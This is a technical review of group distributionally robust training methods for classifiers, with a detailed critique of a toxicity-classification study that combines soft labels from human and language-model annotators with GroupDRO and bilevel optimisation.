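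Martinez Gil, Bertran and Sapiro (2024) propose Bi-level GDRO in *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers*. Ordinary GroupDRO chooses its group weights from training losses, which are of little use for a group whose examples the network has memorised. Bi-level GDRO instead uses each group's error rate on separate data that the classifier doesn't train on. Its outer problem looks for the group weights that maximise the classifier's error, so it needs no trial step and no derivative through training. It does need group labels on both datasets.

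To keep the weights effective, Martinez Gil and colleagues add a modified loss called TempLoss. For a correctly classified example in a group with weight $a$, where $a$ is at most 1, it replaces the margin $u$ with

$$\tilde u = u\left[1 + \big(1 - e^{-\tau u}\big)\left(\frac{1}{a} - 1\right)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a positive constant. For large margins this is close to $u/a$. If two groups have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a margin of 10 counts as 12.5 in the first group and 50 in the second. The second group's loss vanishes much sooner, and training concentrates on the first. For linear classifiers on separable data, the paper proves that the minimum margins training enforces are proportional to the group weights, here four to one. Unlike a fixed shift of 1.4, this ratio remains important as the margins grow.

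| Worst-group error | ERM | GroupDRO | Bi-level GDRO | Bi-level GDRO with TempLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 33.8% | 33.2% | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.0% | 25.5% | 21.8% | 21.9% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10K) | 16.1% | 9.0% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| Census income (Adult) | 44.1% | 24.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% |

Using separate data for the group weights lowered the error on all four datasets, though only slightly on the census data. TempLoss made a clear further difference only on Waterbirds. Even there, the 10.1% error is higher than the 8.6% that Sagawa and colleagues' GroupDRO reached with carefully tuned regularisation, although the two experiments differ in other ways. Bi-level GDRO's practical advantage is that it doesn't depend on early stopping or a strong $\ell_2$ penalty, but the paper doesn't test the method on text.

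Annotator weights partly avoid the fading problem because they change the label. If a network fits every training example perfectly, it reproduces the weighted soft labels, so the weights still matter when annotators disagree, however long training lasts. But such a network may have memorised the labels instead of learning a pattern that carries over to new comments. When all the annotators agree, their weights have no effect at any point in training.

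## What happened when the three techniques were combined for toxicity classification?

Cheng and colleagues combined soft labels, GroupDRO and bilevel optimisation in one toxicity classifier, which outperformed every method they compared it with on three datasets. The gain was largest on chatbot responses, where accuracy on the worst group was 77.8%, compared with 62.6% for plain soft labels. But the experiments don't show how much of that gain comes from GroupDRO and how much from having 1,000 trusted labels. None tests a harm that is missing from the training data. The published scores also suggest that "worst group" means only the worst topic, which could hide a failure to catch toxic texts.

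### Two networks and a small trusted set

The system uses two sizes of RoBERTa, a language model that turns text into features for classification. RoBERTa-large is the toxicity classifier. RoBERTa-base reads the same text and computes a weight for each of six annotators: three people and the language models GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2. The weighted votes form the soft label on which the classifier trains.

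Training follows the loop of trial step, weight update and real step described earlier. Each round uses one batch of texts with the six annotators' votes and one batch of clean texts with trusted labels. The weight update is designed to reduce the loss on the clean group where the classifier does worst. GroupDRO therefore affects the classifier only by changing the soft labels. The classifier's own objective is still the average loss over those labels.

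This arrangement suits the available data because only the 1,000 clean texts need groups. Ordinary GroupDRO needs a group for every training text, and groups that depend on the true label can't be formed when the training set has only votes. Cheng and colleagues also considered training directly on the clean texts with GroupDRO, but expected such a small set to limit performance.

Annotator weights could remove a shortcut in the earlier example, where the chatbot explains how to reach the dark web and then adds "I must remind you that" this is risky. If all three people call the response toxic and all three language models call it non-toxic because of its cautious tone, equal weights give a target of 0.5. If the classifier gets similar toxic responses in the clean set wrong, giving the people more weight on such texts can lower the outer problem's loss. When they have 80% of the weight, the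 target is 0.8, and the classifier learns that a response can be toxic even if it includes a warning.

The weights make no difference when all six annotators agree, though. They probably agree on most plain refusals, which are also likely to be the strongest source of the "I cannot" shortcut. The method can weaken the shortcut through responses the annotators disagree on, but it can't relabel the refusals that created it.

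The published training times give a rough estimate of how often the annotators disagreed. One baseline trains only on texts whose six votes all agree. On the questions, it took 0.03 hours on one GPU, compared with 0.33 hours for majority voting, which uses every text. If training time is proportional to the number of texts, the annotators were unanimous on about 9% of the questions, 75% of the responses and 29% of the HateXplain posts. The learned weights could therefore change the labels of most questions but only about a quarter of the responses.

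### Questions, responses and posts

The security company Sec3 provided the first two datasets and recruited and trained the three human annotators. The same six annotators, including those three, labelled both datasets. They sorted the 6,941 questions into 15 classes: 14 harmful ones based on OpenAI's 2023 usage policy, such as malware, fraud and tailored financial advice, and one for everything else. They labelled the 28,194 responses only as toxic or not, using the 14 harmful classes to define toxicity.

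Each dataset has 1,000 clean texts for the outer problem and a separate test set of about 2,000. Cheng and colleagues never remove a harm category from training and then test on it, so a classifier could get every score they report without learning anything about new kinds of harm. The "out-of-distribution (OOD) risk" in their abstract is a loss on familiar groups.

For HateXplain, they counted both hate speech and offensive posts as toxic and used the majority of the three human votes as the true label. They then asked the same three language models to label the posts, which again gave six votes.

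### The main results

The comparison includes several ways to turn six votes into a training target: majority voting, Snorkel, plain soft labels and an ensemble, which trains a separate classifier for each annotator and combines their predictions by vote. "Average" again means the mean of the groups' accuracies, and every score is the mean of three training runs.

| Accuracy (%) | Responses, average | Responses, worst group | Questions, average | Questions, worst group | HateXplain, average | HateXplain, worst group |
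|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.22 | 59.64 | 73.83 | 66.62 | 71.36 | 65.00 |
| Snorkel | 80.48 | 64.91 | 68.73 | 47.47 | 75.08 | 69.79 |
| Ensemble | 81.10 | 57.89 | 70.70 | 56.57 | 77.24 | 69.75 |
| Plain soft labels | 85.52 | 62.57 | 74.81 | 67.68 | 74.31 | 68.81 |
| Combined method | 89.80 | 77.82 | 78.41 | 69.44 | 79.19 | 72.53 |

On the responses, the combined method beats plain soft labels by 4.3 points on average and by 15.3 points in the worst group. The worst-group score for plain soft labels varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 4.4 points), but the 15.3-point gap is much larger.

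The worst-group result on the questions is far less certain. The combined method gains 1.8 points over plain soft labels, whose score has a standard deviation of 2.0. If the test questions are spread evenly over 15 groups, 1.8 points is two or three questions in the worst group. The 3.6-point gain in average accuracy is more convincing. On HateXplain, the combined method is about two points ahead of the ensemble on average and 2.7 points ahead of Snorkel in the worst group.

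Plain soft labels beat majority voting by an average of 6.3 points on the responses, which is surprising because they hardly changed accuracy in most of the experiments described earlier. One possible reason is that six votes on a two-class task can split three to three. Majority voting must then pick a class arbitrarily, while a soft label of 0.5 pushes the classifier towards neither. The annotators also differed more in quality than a typical group of crowd workers. Cheng and colleagues found Claude-2 much less accurate than the two GPT-4 models.

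The combined method roughly doubles the compute needed for training. On the responses it took 10.4 GPU-hours, compared with 5.2 for plain soft labels. The ratio was 2.2 on the questions and 1.6 on HateXplain. The ensemble used the most compute on the responses, at 19.3 GPU-hours. Once training ends, the developer can discard the network that weights the annotators, so the finished classifier needs no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

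### Is the worst group really a topic?

Cheng and colleagues say they built the groups from topics and true labels together. The topics come from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an algorithm that finds sets of words that tend to appear in the same texts. Sec3 used it to find 15 topics in each of its datasets, and the researchers did the same for HateXplain.

One response topic has "sorry", "provide", "language", "model" and "illegal" among its ten most typical words, so it probably consists mainly of refusals. A group of toxic responses within that topic would be a good test of the refusal shortcut. Other topics are much vaguer. One question topic's typical words include "way", "want", "best", "good", "rob" and "kill", which could describe questions about several unrelated harms.

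Fifteen topics and two labels would give 30 groups of responses, with an average of 33 clean texts each. Fifteen topics and 15 classes would give up to 225 groups of questions, with an average of four or five clean texts each. Cheng and colleagues don't report the actual group sizes.

Their scores are hard to reconcile with groups of this kind, as two weak baselines on HateXplain show. Average-label learning minimises the average loss over all the labels that any annotator chose, and PRODEN starts the same way but gradually settles on one label per text. Average-label learning had an average accuracy of 61.63% and PRODEN had 38.37%. Neither score varied between the three runs, and the two add up to exactly 100%. Almost certainly, one classifier labelled every post toxic and the other labelled every post non-toxic.

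The test groups must have mixed toxic and non-toxic posts, most likely because they were defined by topic alone. If each group contained posts with only one true label, a classifier that always gave the same answer would get 0% on every group with the other label, but the worst-group accuracies in the same table are 50.29% and 28.57%. Average-label learning also had identical scores in every run on the questions and the responses, and its worst-group accuracy was above zero there too. The training loss may still have used groups that combined topic and label.

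The difference matters because one class can make up most of a topic. On the responses, average-label learning got 9.25% right in its worst topic. If it again gave the same answer every time, about 91% of the responses in that topic belonged to the other class. A classifier could then miss every response of the rarer class and still score about 91% there, well above the 77.8% reported for the worst group. Separate rates for missed toxic texts and false alarms would show whether this happened, but Cheng and colleagues report only accuracy.

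### What a batch of 16 can measure

Both networks train with a batch size of 16. If the clean batches are the same size and the 15 topics are equally common, a random batch contains texts from about ten topics, usually one or two from each. With 30 equally common groups, it contains texts from about 13 groups. The highest group loss in a batch will therefore often be the loss on a single difficult text.

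Sagawa and colleagues' GroupDRO algorithm reduces this noise by carrying group weights over from one batch to the next, so a single high-loss text has little effect. Cheng and colleagues give only the formula for the largest group loss and don't explain how they handle groups that are absent from a batch. If the algorithm takes the highest loss in each batch, much of the outer optimisation goes into reducing the loss on individual hard texts, including any whose "clean" label is wrong.

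If the training and clean batches are equally large, fifteen passes through the 28,194 responses would also use each of the 1,000 clean responses about 420 times. This repetition gives plenty of opportunity to overfit the clean set. The test scores remain fair because the test texts are separate, but a larger clean set might improve them.

### Clean labels or GroupDRO?

The combined method differs from plain soft labels in three ways. It learns the annotators' weights, uses 1,000 trusted labels to do so, and evaluates the weights by the clean loss on the worst group. A simple experiment would isolate GroupDRO's effect by having the outer problem minimise the average clean loss and keeping everything else the same, but Cheng and colleagues don't report one.

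They do report results for adding GroupDRO to other methods, and for replacing it in the outer problem with CVaR, the loss on the hardest individual texts.

| Accuracy (%) | Responses, average | Responses, worst group | Questions, average | Questions, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.22 | 59.64 | 73.83 | 66.62 |
| Majority vote with GroupDRO | 79.80 | 62.26 | 74.88 | 68.16 |
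| Snorkel | 80.48 | 64.91 | 68.73 | 47.47 |
| Snorkel with GroupDRO | 81.33 | 66.74 | 69.10 | 47.80 |
| GroupDRO on the 1,000 clean texts only | 84.95 | 67.11 | 65.27 | 54.07 |
| Learned annotator weights, CVaR | 86.72 | 68.30 | 75.76 | 66.70 |
| Learned annotator weights, GroupDRO | 89.80 | 77.82 | 78.41 | 69.44 |

Adding GroupDRO to methods that first pick one label per text helped only a little, raising worst-group accuracy by 0.3 to 3.4 points across four such methods and both datasets. GroupDRO had to form its groups from inferred labels in these tests, and many of those labels must have been wrong, so it may help more with correct ones.

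Clean labels clearly help on the responses. A classifier trained on only the 1,000 clean responses reached 84.95% on average and 67.11% in the worst group. Majority voting and Snorkel did worse with about 28 times as many responses, even with GroupDRO. Most of the baselines in the main comparison didn't train on these clean labels, which put them at a disadvantage unrelated to soft labels or robust training.

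Training on the clean set alone worked badly on the questions. With 15 classes, 1,000 questions provide only about 67 examples per class, and the classifier has hundreds of millions of parameters. Zhou and colleagues warn that distributionally robust training tends to overfit in large models like this one, so this baseline understates how useful the clean labels are. A stronger baseline would train on all the plain soft labels first and then fine-tune on the clean texts, which worked nearly as well as learned weights in one of Ren and colleagues' experiments.

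The CVaR variant is the best available evidence that GroupDRO matters. It uses the same clean texts and learned weights, but its worst-group accuracy is lower than with GroupDRO, by 9.5 points on the responses and 2.7 points on the questions. On the questions, it is also slightly below that of plain soft labels. Knowing the groups in the clean set therefore seems to help a good deal, at least on the responses.

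However, CVaR isn't a substitute for the missing experiment, because focusing on the hardest texts could work better or worse than minimising the average. *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Domain Generalization*, a set of slides by Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) on their MAPLE method, lists worst-group accuracies for image classifiers of 72.6% with ordinary training, 75.9% with CVaR DRO and 91.4% with GroupDRO. If the outer problem behaved the same way, an average loss would do slightly worse than CVaR, and GroupDRO would account for most of the gain on the responses. But the image classifiers were trained directly on each loss, with no annotator weights in between, so the pattern may not carry over.

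### Whom the method learns to trust

Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiments with only the three people's labels, and again with only the three language models' labels. Their method still beat every baseline in both cases. On the responses, its worst-group accuracy stayed above 70%, while they report that no baseline exceeded 60%.

In these runs, the language models' labels generally gave better results on the questions, while the people's labels gave better results on the responses. For the baselines, adding the language models' votes on the responses made the classifier much worse than using the people's votes alone. The combined method improved when it used all six annotators. This is good evidence for the learned weights, since a method that can detect poor labels should lose little when given more of them.

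It is less clear that the weights need to depend on the text. A developer could learn a single weight for each annotator from the same clean set, which would take only six numbers instead of a second language model. Cheng and colleagues argue that annotators' reliability varies with the text, but they don't test fixed learned weights. One baseline, Participant-Mine voting, gives each annotator a fixed weight and beat majority voting by only 0.9 points on average on the responses. But it estimates reliability without clean labels and picks one label per text, so its result doesn't show how well fixed weights learned from the clean set would work.

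The classifier was also more accurate than any of its annotators on the responses. On the questions, it was about as accurate as GPT-4 Turbo and much more accurate than each human annotator. A classifier can beat its annotators if their mistakes differ, because it learns what their votes have in common. Training here also used the clean set to correct mistakes the annotators shared.

### Who decides the truth?

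HateXplain is an unusual test of annotator weights because the majority of the three human votes defines the true label. Ignoring the language models' votes would therefore give the correct label for every training post. If the baselines used all six votes, as the description implies, the language models' votes made their training labels less accurate. The combined method could correct for this by learning to give the human votes more weight.

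The HateXplain result shows that 1,000 clean labels are enough to learn, at least in part, whose votes count. But the learned weights were not compared with ordinary training on the human majority, which is what most developers would do with this dataset. That baseline could well match or exceed the combined method's 79.2% average.

For the two company datasets, Cheng and colleagues call the trusted labels "ground truth" without explaining who assigned them or how. The test labels presumably come from the same process, so part of the gain may come from learning its conventions, such as whether a cautious explanation of Tor counts as toxic. A company with a fixed moderation policy wants a classifier to learn its conventions, but a company with a different policy couldn't expect the same accuracy and would have to label its own clean set.

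Cheng and colleagues say they collect several labels to capture the diversity of human views on toxicity. But because the clean labels are hard, the method learns to favour annotators who agree with them, even where the disagreement comes from different values. The researchers also don't measure how well the classifier's probabilities are calibrated or how closely they match the annotators' split, although better probabilities were the main benefit of soft labels in the studies described earlier.

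### Did the shortcut disappear?

Cheng and colleagues examined the refusal shortcut with an explanation method that removes one block of a response at a time and measures how much the classifier's logits change. In their published example, a toxic response about the dark web, the sentence on reaching it through Tor most influenced the verdict, while phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" had little influence.

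A classifier without the shortcut should behave this way, but a single response can't show how often it does. The researchers don't report the corresponding result for a classifier trained on plain soft labels, so the example also doesn't show that the combined method is responsible. Feng and colleagues' test for guard models would be more informative. Adding a refusal sentence to every toxic response in the test set and counting how many verdicts change would directly measure how much each classifier relies on the shortcut.

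### What the convergence theorems prove

Cheng and colleagues also prove two theorems about their training loop. Neither gives much reason to expect good annotator weights.

The first theorem concludes that the worst-group loss on the clean set, $R$, never rises from one training step to the next. It assumes that $R$ is smooth, so that its slope changes gradually, with a constant $\beta$ limiting how fast. It also assumes that at every step

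$$\nabla_\theta R(\theta') \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta; w) \;\ge\; k\,\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta; w)\|^2$$

for some constant $k$, where $\theta'$ is the classifier after the trial step and $L$ is the training loss on the soft labels. The result then holds for any inner step size up to $2k/\beta$.

The largest of several group losses is generally not smooth. Suppose a classifier has one parameter and two groups with losses $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$. The second loss is larger below $\theta = 0.5$ and the first is larger above it, so the slope of the maximum jumps from −1 to +1 at that point. The worst-group loss is also lowest there, so training moves toward the point where the smoothness assumption fails. A smoothed version of the maximum would avoid this, but the theorem would then apply to a different loss.

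The inequality is a bigger problem because it comes close to assuming the conclusion. If the dot product is positive, a small step that lowers the training loss also lowers the worst-group clean loss. The annotator weights are supposed to produce this agreement, but the theorem assumes it at every step. The theorem would apply equally to fixed or random weights that happened to satisfy the inequality. Also, the left side is zero at a smooth minimum of $R$, so the inequality can hold there only if the training gradient is zero too.

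The proof also has a smaller gap. It replaces the gradient of $R$ at the old parameters with the gradient at the new ones without justification, though a stricter limit on the step size could probably fix this. It also treats the gradients as exact, while training estimates them from small batches. Even if both problems were fixed, the theorem would only show that the loss never rises. The loss could still stop at a high value, so the theorem doesn't support the claim that the classifier will perform well on its worst group.

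The second theorem bounds the outer gradient, which measures how the clean loss changes with the annotator weights. If training runs for $T$ steps with an outer step size of $\alpha = k_1/\sqrt{T}$ and an inner step size of $\mu = k_2/T$, for constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, then the expected squared size of the outer gradient is at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ at some point during training. Cheng and colleagues infer that if the clean loss is convex in the weights, the weights gradually approach their best possible values.

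The paper's own equations suggest a less encouraging reading. As the earlier derivation showed, the one-step outer gradient contains the inner step size $\mu$ as a factor. In their proof, the researchers use this to derive the bound

$$\|\nabla_w R\| \;\le\; \mu\,\sigma\,\sigma'$$

where $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are fixed limits on the size of the derivatives involved. Substituting $\mu = k_2/T$ gives

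$$\|\nabla_w R\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{(k_2\,\sigma\,\sigma')^2}{T^2}$$

which shrinks much faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$ and holds for any weights at all. The outer gradient vanishes because the trial step becomes tiny, whether or not the weights are good. A system that always trusted the worst annotator would satisfy the same bound.

The same step sizes also keep the weights almost where they started. If all the constants equal 1 and training takes 10,000 steps, each outer gradient is at most 0.0001 and the outer step size is 0.01. Each update then changes the weighting network's parameters by at most 0.000001, and all 10,000 updates together change them by at most 0.01. Longer training lowers this limit, to 0.001 for a million steps.

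This is an inference from the equations, and Cheng and colleagues don't draw it themselves. It doesn't count against their experiments, which needn't use step sizes that shrink in this way. A more useful theorem would bound the outer gradient after dividing it by $\mu$ to remove the factor that makes it vanish. It could also bound the gradient for a fully trained classifier, since the outer problem is about that classifier.

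### Later work on the same idea

The closest later method, from Qiao et al.'s *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, uses a small set with group labels to guide training on a larger set without them, much as Cheng and colleagues do. Qiao et al. first learn features from the larger set and then repeatedly retrain only the last layer. They reweight the training examples using influence functions, which estimate how each example's weight affects the loss on the small set. This avoids differentiating through the training of the whole network, and they report better results than earlier methods that need as many group labels or more.

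But their method weights whole examples, so it can't separate reliable from unreliable annotators of the same text, and their study isn't a replication of the toxicity experiments. The case for combining all three techniques still seems to rest on the original experiments, which used three training runs per method and the same 1,000 clean texts to guide every run on a dataset.

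## Do these techniques help when the shift goes beyond the training groups?

GroupDRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the training groups. Robust training might still help with texts from outside those groups, but there is little evidence that it does. The largest gain on toxic comments comes from Shen and colleagues' bilevel method, which raised worst-group accuracy from 34.8% to 59.5% after the comments in one group had changed. However, their validation set almost certainly contained comments of the changed kind. None of the robust training studies discussed here withholds a whole category of harm from training.

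### A bound that loses force

Suppose that a share $d$ of new texts lies outside every mixture of the training groups, and that the classifier's average loss on those texts is $L_U$. If no text can have a loss above $B$, the total loss is

$$(1-d)\sum_g q_g L_g + d\,L_U \;\le\; (1-d)\max_g L_g + dB$$

The first term applies the old guarantee to a smaller share of the texts, and the second uses the worst case for the rest.

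Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the bound needs a cap on the loss. If the classifier never gives any class a probability below 0.01, the cap $B$ is 4.6. With a worst-group loss of 0.5, the bound rises to 0.91 when unseen texts make up only 10% of the traffic.

Error rates are easier to interpret because $B$ is 1. The next table compares two imaginary classifiers, one with a worst-group error of 20% after robust training and the other with 40% after ordinary training.

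| Share of texts outside the groups | Error bound, robust training | Error bound, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 1% | 20.8% | 40.6% |
| 10% | 28% | 46% |
| 30% | 44% | 58% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The robust classifier's advantage is proportional to the share of familiar texts, so it shrinks as that share falls. Once more than 37.5% of the texts are unfamiliar, the bound on its performance is worse than random guessing.

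A classifier can satisfy the bound with a small $d$ and still miss every instance of a new kind of threat. If the threat makes up 1% of the traffic, it barely changes the bound because it has little weight in the average. For the new threat on its own, $d$ is 1, so any error rate satisfies the bound.

### When robustness could carry over

The bound is pessimistic, since few classifiers get every unfamiliar text wrong. If the loss on unseen texts exceeds the worst-group loss by at most $\delta$, the bound becomes

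$$(1-d)\max_g L_g + d\left(\max_g L_g + \delta\right) = \max_g L_g + d\,\delta$$

If the worst-group error is 20%, the error on unseen texts is at most 30%, and $d = 0.3$, the limit is 23% instead of 44%. GroupDRO lowers the worst-group loss but does not directly control $\delta$, which depends on what the new texts have in common with the old ones.

GroupDRO may help when a new harm shares its causal features (those that make the text harmful) with known harms. For example, many scams press the victim to pay quickly and tell nobody. If each known scam has its own group, GroupDRO penalises a classifier that relies on a feature found in only some of them. A classifier that learns to recognise pressure and secrecy could then catch a new scam. But a large network can also learn a separate cue for each known scam, which lowers every group's loss without helping the network detect new ones.

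Robust training can also help by reducing the weight of a misleading cue. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence in log-odds, where positive numbers favour "toxic". A chatbot response contains recognisable instructions for wrongdoing, worth +2, and the phrase "I cannot", worth −3. The total is −1, a toxicity score of 0.27. If training reduces the phrase's weight to −0.5, the total is +1.5 and the score is 0.82. This works for any harm whose instructions the classifier recognises, even one with no training examples. If the classifier detects no wrongdoing in the response, the same change raises the score only from 0.05 to 0.38, which is still below a threshold of 0.5.

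Removing a shortcut can also make a classifier miss new harms. A classifier that treats every mention of a minority as a sign of toxicity would catch a new form of abuse against that minority, though for a bad reason, while a fairer classifier might miss it. Whether robustness carries over therefore has to be tested, and most experiments test only the mildest shift, in which the examples within a known group change.

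### Preparing for nearby texts

Hierarchical DRO extends GroupDRO to within-group shifts. Its inventors, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, consider not only every mixture of the groups but also small changes to the examples in each group. They measure those changes in the features $z$ that feed the network's last layer. The training objective is

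$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\;\max_{\|z'-z_i\|\le \epsilon_g} \ell(z',y_i)$$

where $\ell(z', y_i)$ is the loss when the last layer receives the features $z'$ instead of the real ones, $z_i$. The label stays the same, so the method doesn't prepare for a change in the definition of harm.

Each training step first moves an example's features up to a distance $\epsilon_g$ in the direction that raises the loss. It then updates the group weights as in GroupDRO, using the raised losses, and finally trains the classifier on the altered features.

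With two classes and a linear last layer, Shen and colleagues show that the worst change has a simple formula. If $u$ is the example's margin and $w$ is the vector of last-layer weights, the loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(u-\epsilon_g\|w\|)}\right)$$

If the margin is 2, the weight vector has length 1.5 and the distance is 0.4, the effective margin falls by 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 to 1.4, and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.22. The classifier therefore needs a wider margin to reach the same loss.

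The distance shrinks as a group grows, as does GroupDRO's allowance for small groups. Jo and colleagues set the distance to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ for a group of $n_g$ examples, so a group of 100 gets ten times the distance of a group of 10,000.

The method was tested on image datasets in which one small group changed between training and test. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl such as mallards in training and seabirds such as gulls in the test. In a set of coloured handwritten digits, one group's test images were rotated by 90 degrees.

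| Worst-group accuracy | GroupDRO, no change | GroupDRO, group changed | Hierarchical DRO, no change | Hierarchical DRO, group changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |

GroupDRO's accuracy on CelebA fell by nearly 30 points under a shift involving glasses, and hierarchical DRO recovered about 12 of those points. On Waterbirds, the shift reduced both methods' accuracy only slightly. The digit result is uncertain because GroupDRO's accuracy varied widely across its three runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points.

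The CelebA change also makes glasses misleading, not just unfamiliar on blond men. The training set has no blond men with glasses but keeps other men with glasses, so a model can learn that glasses on a man mean non-blond hair, which is the wrong answer in the test. Heatmaps for several misclassified images fit this explanation, since GroupDRO's network focused on the face or glasses while hierarchical DRO's focused on the hair.

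Group structure seems to matter. When Jo and colleagues moved examples within one common distance, ignoring groups, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds was much lower at every distance they tried. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), which proposes another method for uncertainty within groups, also reports that DRO without groups sometimes did worse than ERM.

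Choosing $\epsilon$ is hard because nobody knows how far future examples will shift. Jo and colleagues order each group's training examples by similarity, hold out the 20% at one end and then the 20% at the other, and choose the $\epsilon$ that gives the best accuracy on the small group's held-out examples. For waterbirds, one end had mostly long beaks and the other mostly short ones. The procedure uses no information about the test shift, which makes the later gain more credible. A moderation team could do something similar by holding out its most unusual fraud messages.

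Even so, hierarchical DRO protects only against shifts that stay close to the training examples in the network's feature space. A misspelt request may stay close to the plain request in that space, but a new code word could move it far away. The paper leaves applying the method to text for future work.

### Learning how much robustness to use

Shen and colleagues took up hierarchical DRO on text and replaced the manual choice of settings with bilevel optimisation. They also learn how strongly to favour the groups with high losses. The inner problem chooses the group weights $w_g$ to maximise

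$$\sum_{g=1}^{G} w_g L_g - \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(w_g-\frac{1}{G}\right)^2$$

where $G$ is the number of groups and $\eta$ is a penalty on unequal weights. Suppose three groups have a loss of 0.2 and a fourth has a loss of 1.0. With $\eta = 1$, the fourth group gets a weight of 0.85. With $\eta = 10$, it gets 0.31, not far from an equal share. At $\eta = 0$ it gets all the weight, as in GroupDRO.

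The inner problem trains only the last layer, using the training set. The outer problem learns $\eta$, the distances $\epsilon_g$ and the encoder, which turns text into features, by minimising the worst-group loss on the validation set. The method therefore uses the validation set to train most of the network, not only to select a few settings.

For the text experiment, the researchers divided CivilComments into four groups, according to whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions Black people. They made the toxic comments that mention Black people differ between training and test, so that only the test comments also mention white people. They ran each method three times.

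| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 34.8% | 87.8% |
| Last-layer retraining, training data only | 40.8% | 87.9% |
| Hierarchical DRO | 40.8% | 88.0% |
| Bilevel, no feature changes | 57.9% | 79.1% |
| Bilevel, one learned $\epsilon$ | 59.5% | 78.5% |
| Bilevel, a learned $\epsilon_g$ for each group | 57.4% | 78.5% |

Hierarchical DRO's six-point lead over GroupDRO is no larger than the standard deviation of GroupDRO's score. The bilevel methods are clearly better in the worst group, by at least 16 points. The version without feature changes is only 1.6 points behind the best one, so learning $\epsilon$ contributes little to that gain.

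The best bilevel method's average accuracy is 9.3 points lower than GroupDRO's. If every comment counts equally, that is about 12,500 more mistakes on 134,155 test comments, while the changed group has only 1,910 comments. Most of the additional mistakes are probably false alarms, since toxic comments are a small minority of the test set. It would therefore be useful to know how GroupDRO performs with a threshold low enough to bring its average accuracy down to 78.5%.

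The bilevel method with a distance for each group also takes less time than hierarchical DRO when tuning is included. On CivilComments, one run of the bilevel method took 3,912 seconds. Hierarchical DRO took 625 seconds per run but needed 16 runs to search for its settings, or about 10,000 seconds in total.

### Had the method already seen the shift?

The meaning of the 59.5% depends on whether the validation set contained toxic comments that mention both Black and white people. The published counts strongly suggest that it did. The researchers moved 1,278 such comments from the training set to the test set, and moved 905 toxic comments that mention Black people but not white people from the test set to the training set. They moved nothing into or out of the validation set, which had 533 toxic comments about Black people before and after the change.

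Before the change, 41% of the toxic comments about Black people in the training set also mentioned white people, the same share as in the test set. If the validation set was similar, about 220 of its 533 comments were of the kind that the training set lacked after the change. The bilevel method trained its encoder on these labelled comments, whereas GroupDRO and hierarchical DRO used the validation set only to choose settings.

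The change also creates a shortcut, as it did with the glasses. After the researchers removed the toxic examples, every training comment that mentioned both Black and white people was non-toxic. A classifier could learn that this combination is safe, and GroupDRO would have trouble detecting the problem because its groups don't account for mentions of white people. The 220 or so validation comments contradict the shortcut, so any method that trains on them has a good chance of unlearning it.

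The gain therefore shows that a few hundred labelled examples of a new variant help, not that the classifier is robust to variants nobody has labelled. This is still useful to a moderation team that spots a new pattern and can quickly label some examples. But the team might do as well by adding those examples to the training set and running ordinary GroupDRO. Comparing the two approaches would separate the benefit of bilevel optimisation from that of the extra data.

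The shift was also mild. The training set still had toxic comments about Black people and toxic comments about white people, so only the combination was new. Comments that mention both may also be harder to classify in general, so the shift may not explain all of GroupDRO's errors.

In the digit experiment, Shen and colleagues rotated the validation images as well as the test images, because results had varied too much between runs when they rotated only the test images. CelebA is the exception, because they moved the ten blond men with glasses out of the validation set, so neither the last layer nor the encoder ever trained on one.

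On that dataset, worst-group accuracy was 59.2% for GroupDRO, 72.4% for hierarchical DRO and 82.8% for the bilevel method with a learned distance for each group. These results are the best evidence that the approach can help with a variant missing from both sets. Feature changes may matter more here as well, since the bilevel method reached only 77.0% without them. But a simple search over fixed distances reached 82.5%, so learning the distances brought no clear benefit. The changed group has only 116 test images, so the bilevel method's lead over hierarchical DRO is about 12 images.

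The paper's theory doesn't settle this question because its bound on the true worst-group loss assumes that training, validation and test examples in each group follow the same distribution. The shifts in the experiments violate that assumption. One term in the bound grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of learned settings and $n$ is the size of the smallest validation group. For two settings and 533 comments, this is 0.06, leaving out constants and a logarithm. If the encoder's tens of millions of parameters count as settings, the value is in the hundreds, which makes the bound useless.

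### When few comments have group labels

Group labels are expensive, so a developer may have them for only a small sample. The developer can use that sample to train a second model that predicts the groups. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, Ghosal and Li (2023) propose PG-DRO, which keeps the predicted probabilities instead of assigning every example to its most likely group. These probabilities are soft labels for group membership, not for toxicity.

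If $\gamma_{ig}$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, the loss of that group is the weighted average

$$L_g = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ig}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i \gamma_{ig}}$$

Suppose one toxic comment has a 0.9 probability of being about Black people and a loss of 0.5, while another has a probability of 0.2 and a loss of 2.0. The group's loss is the probability-weighted average, (0.45 + 0.40) / 1.1 = 0.77. Hard assignment would leave out the second comment and give 0.5. PG-DRO then minimises the largest group loss, with the same adjustment for small groups as GroupDRO.

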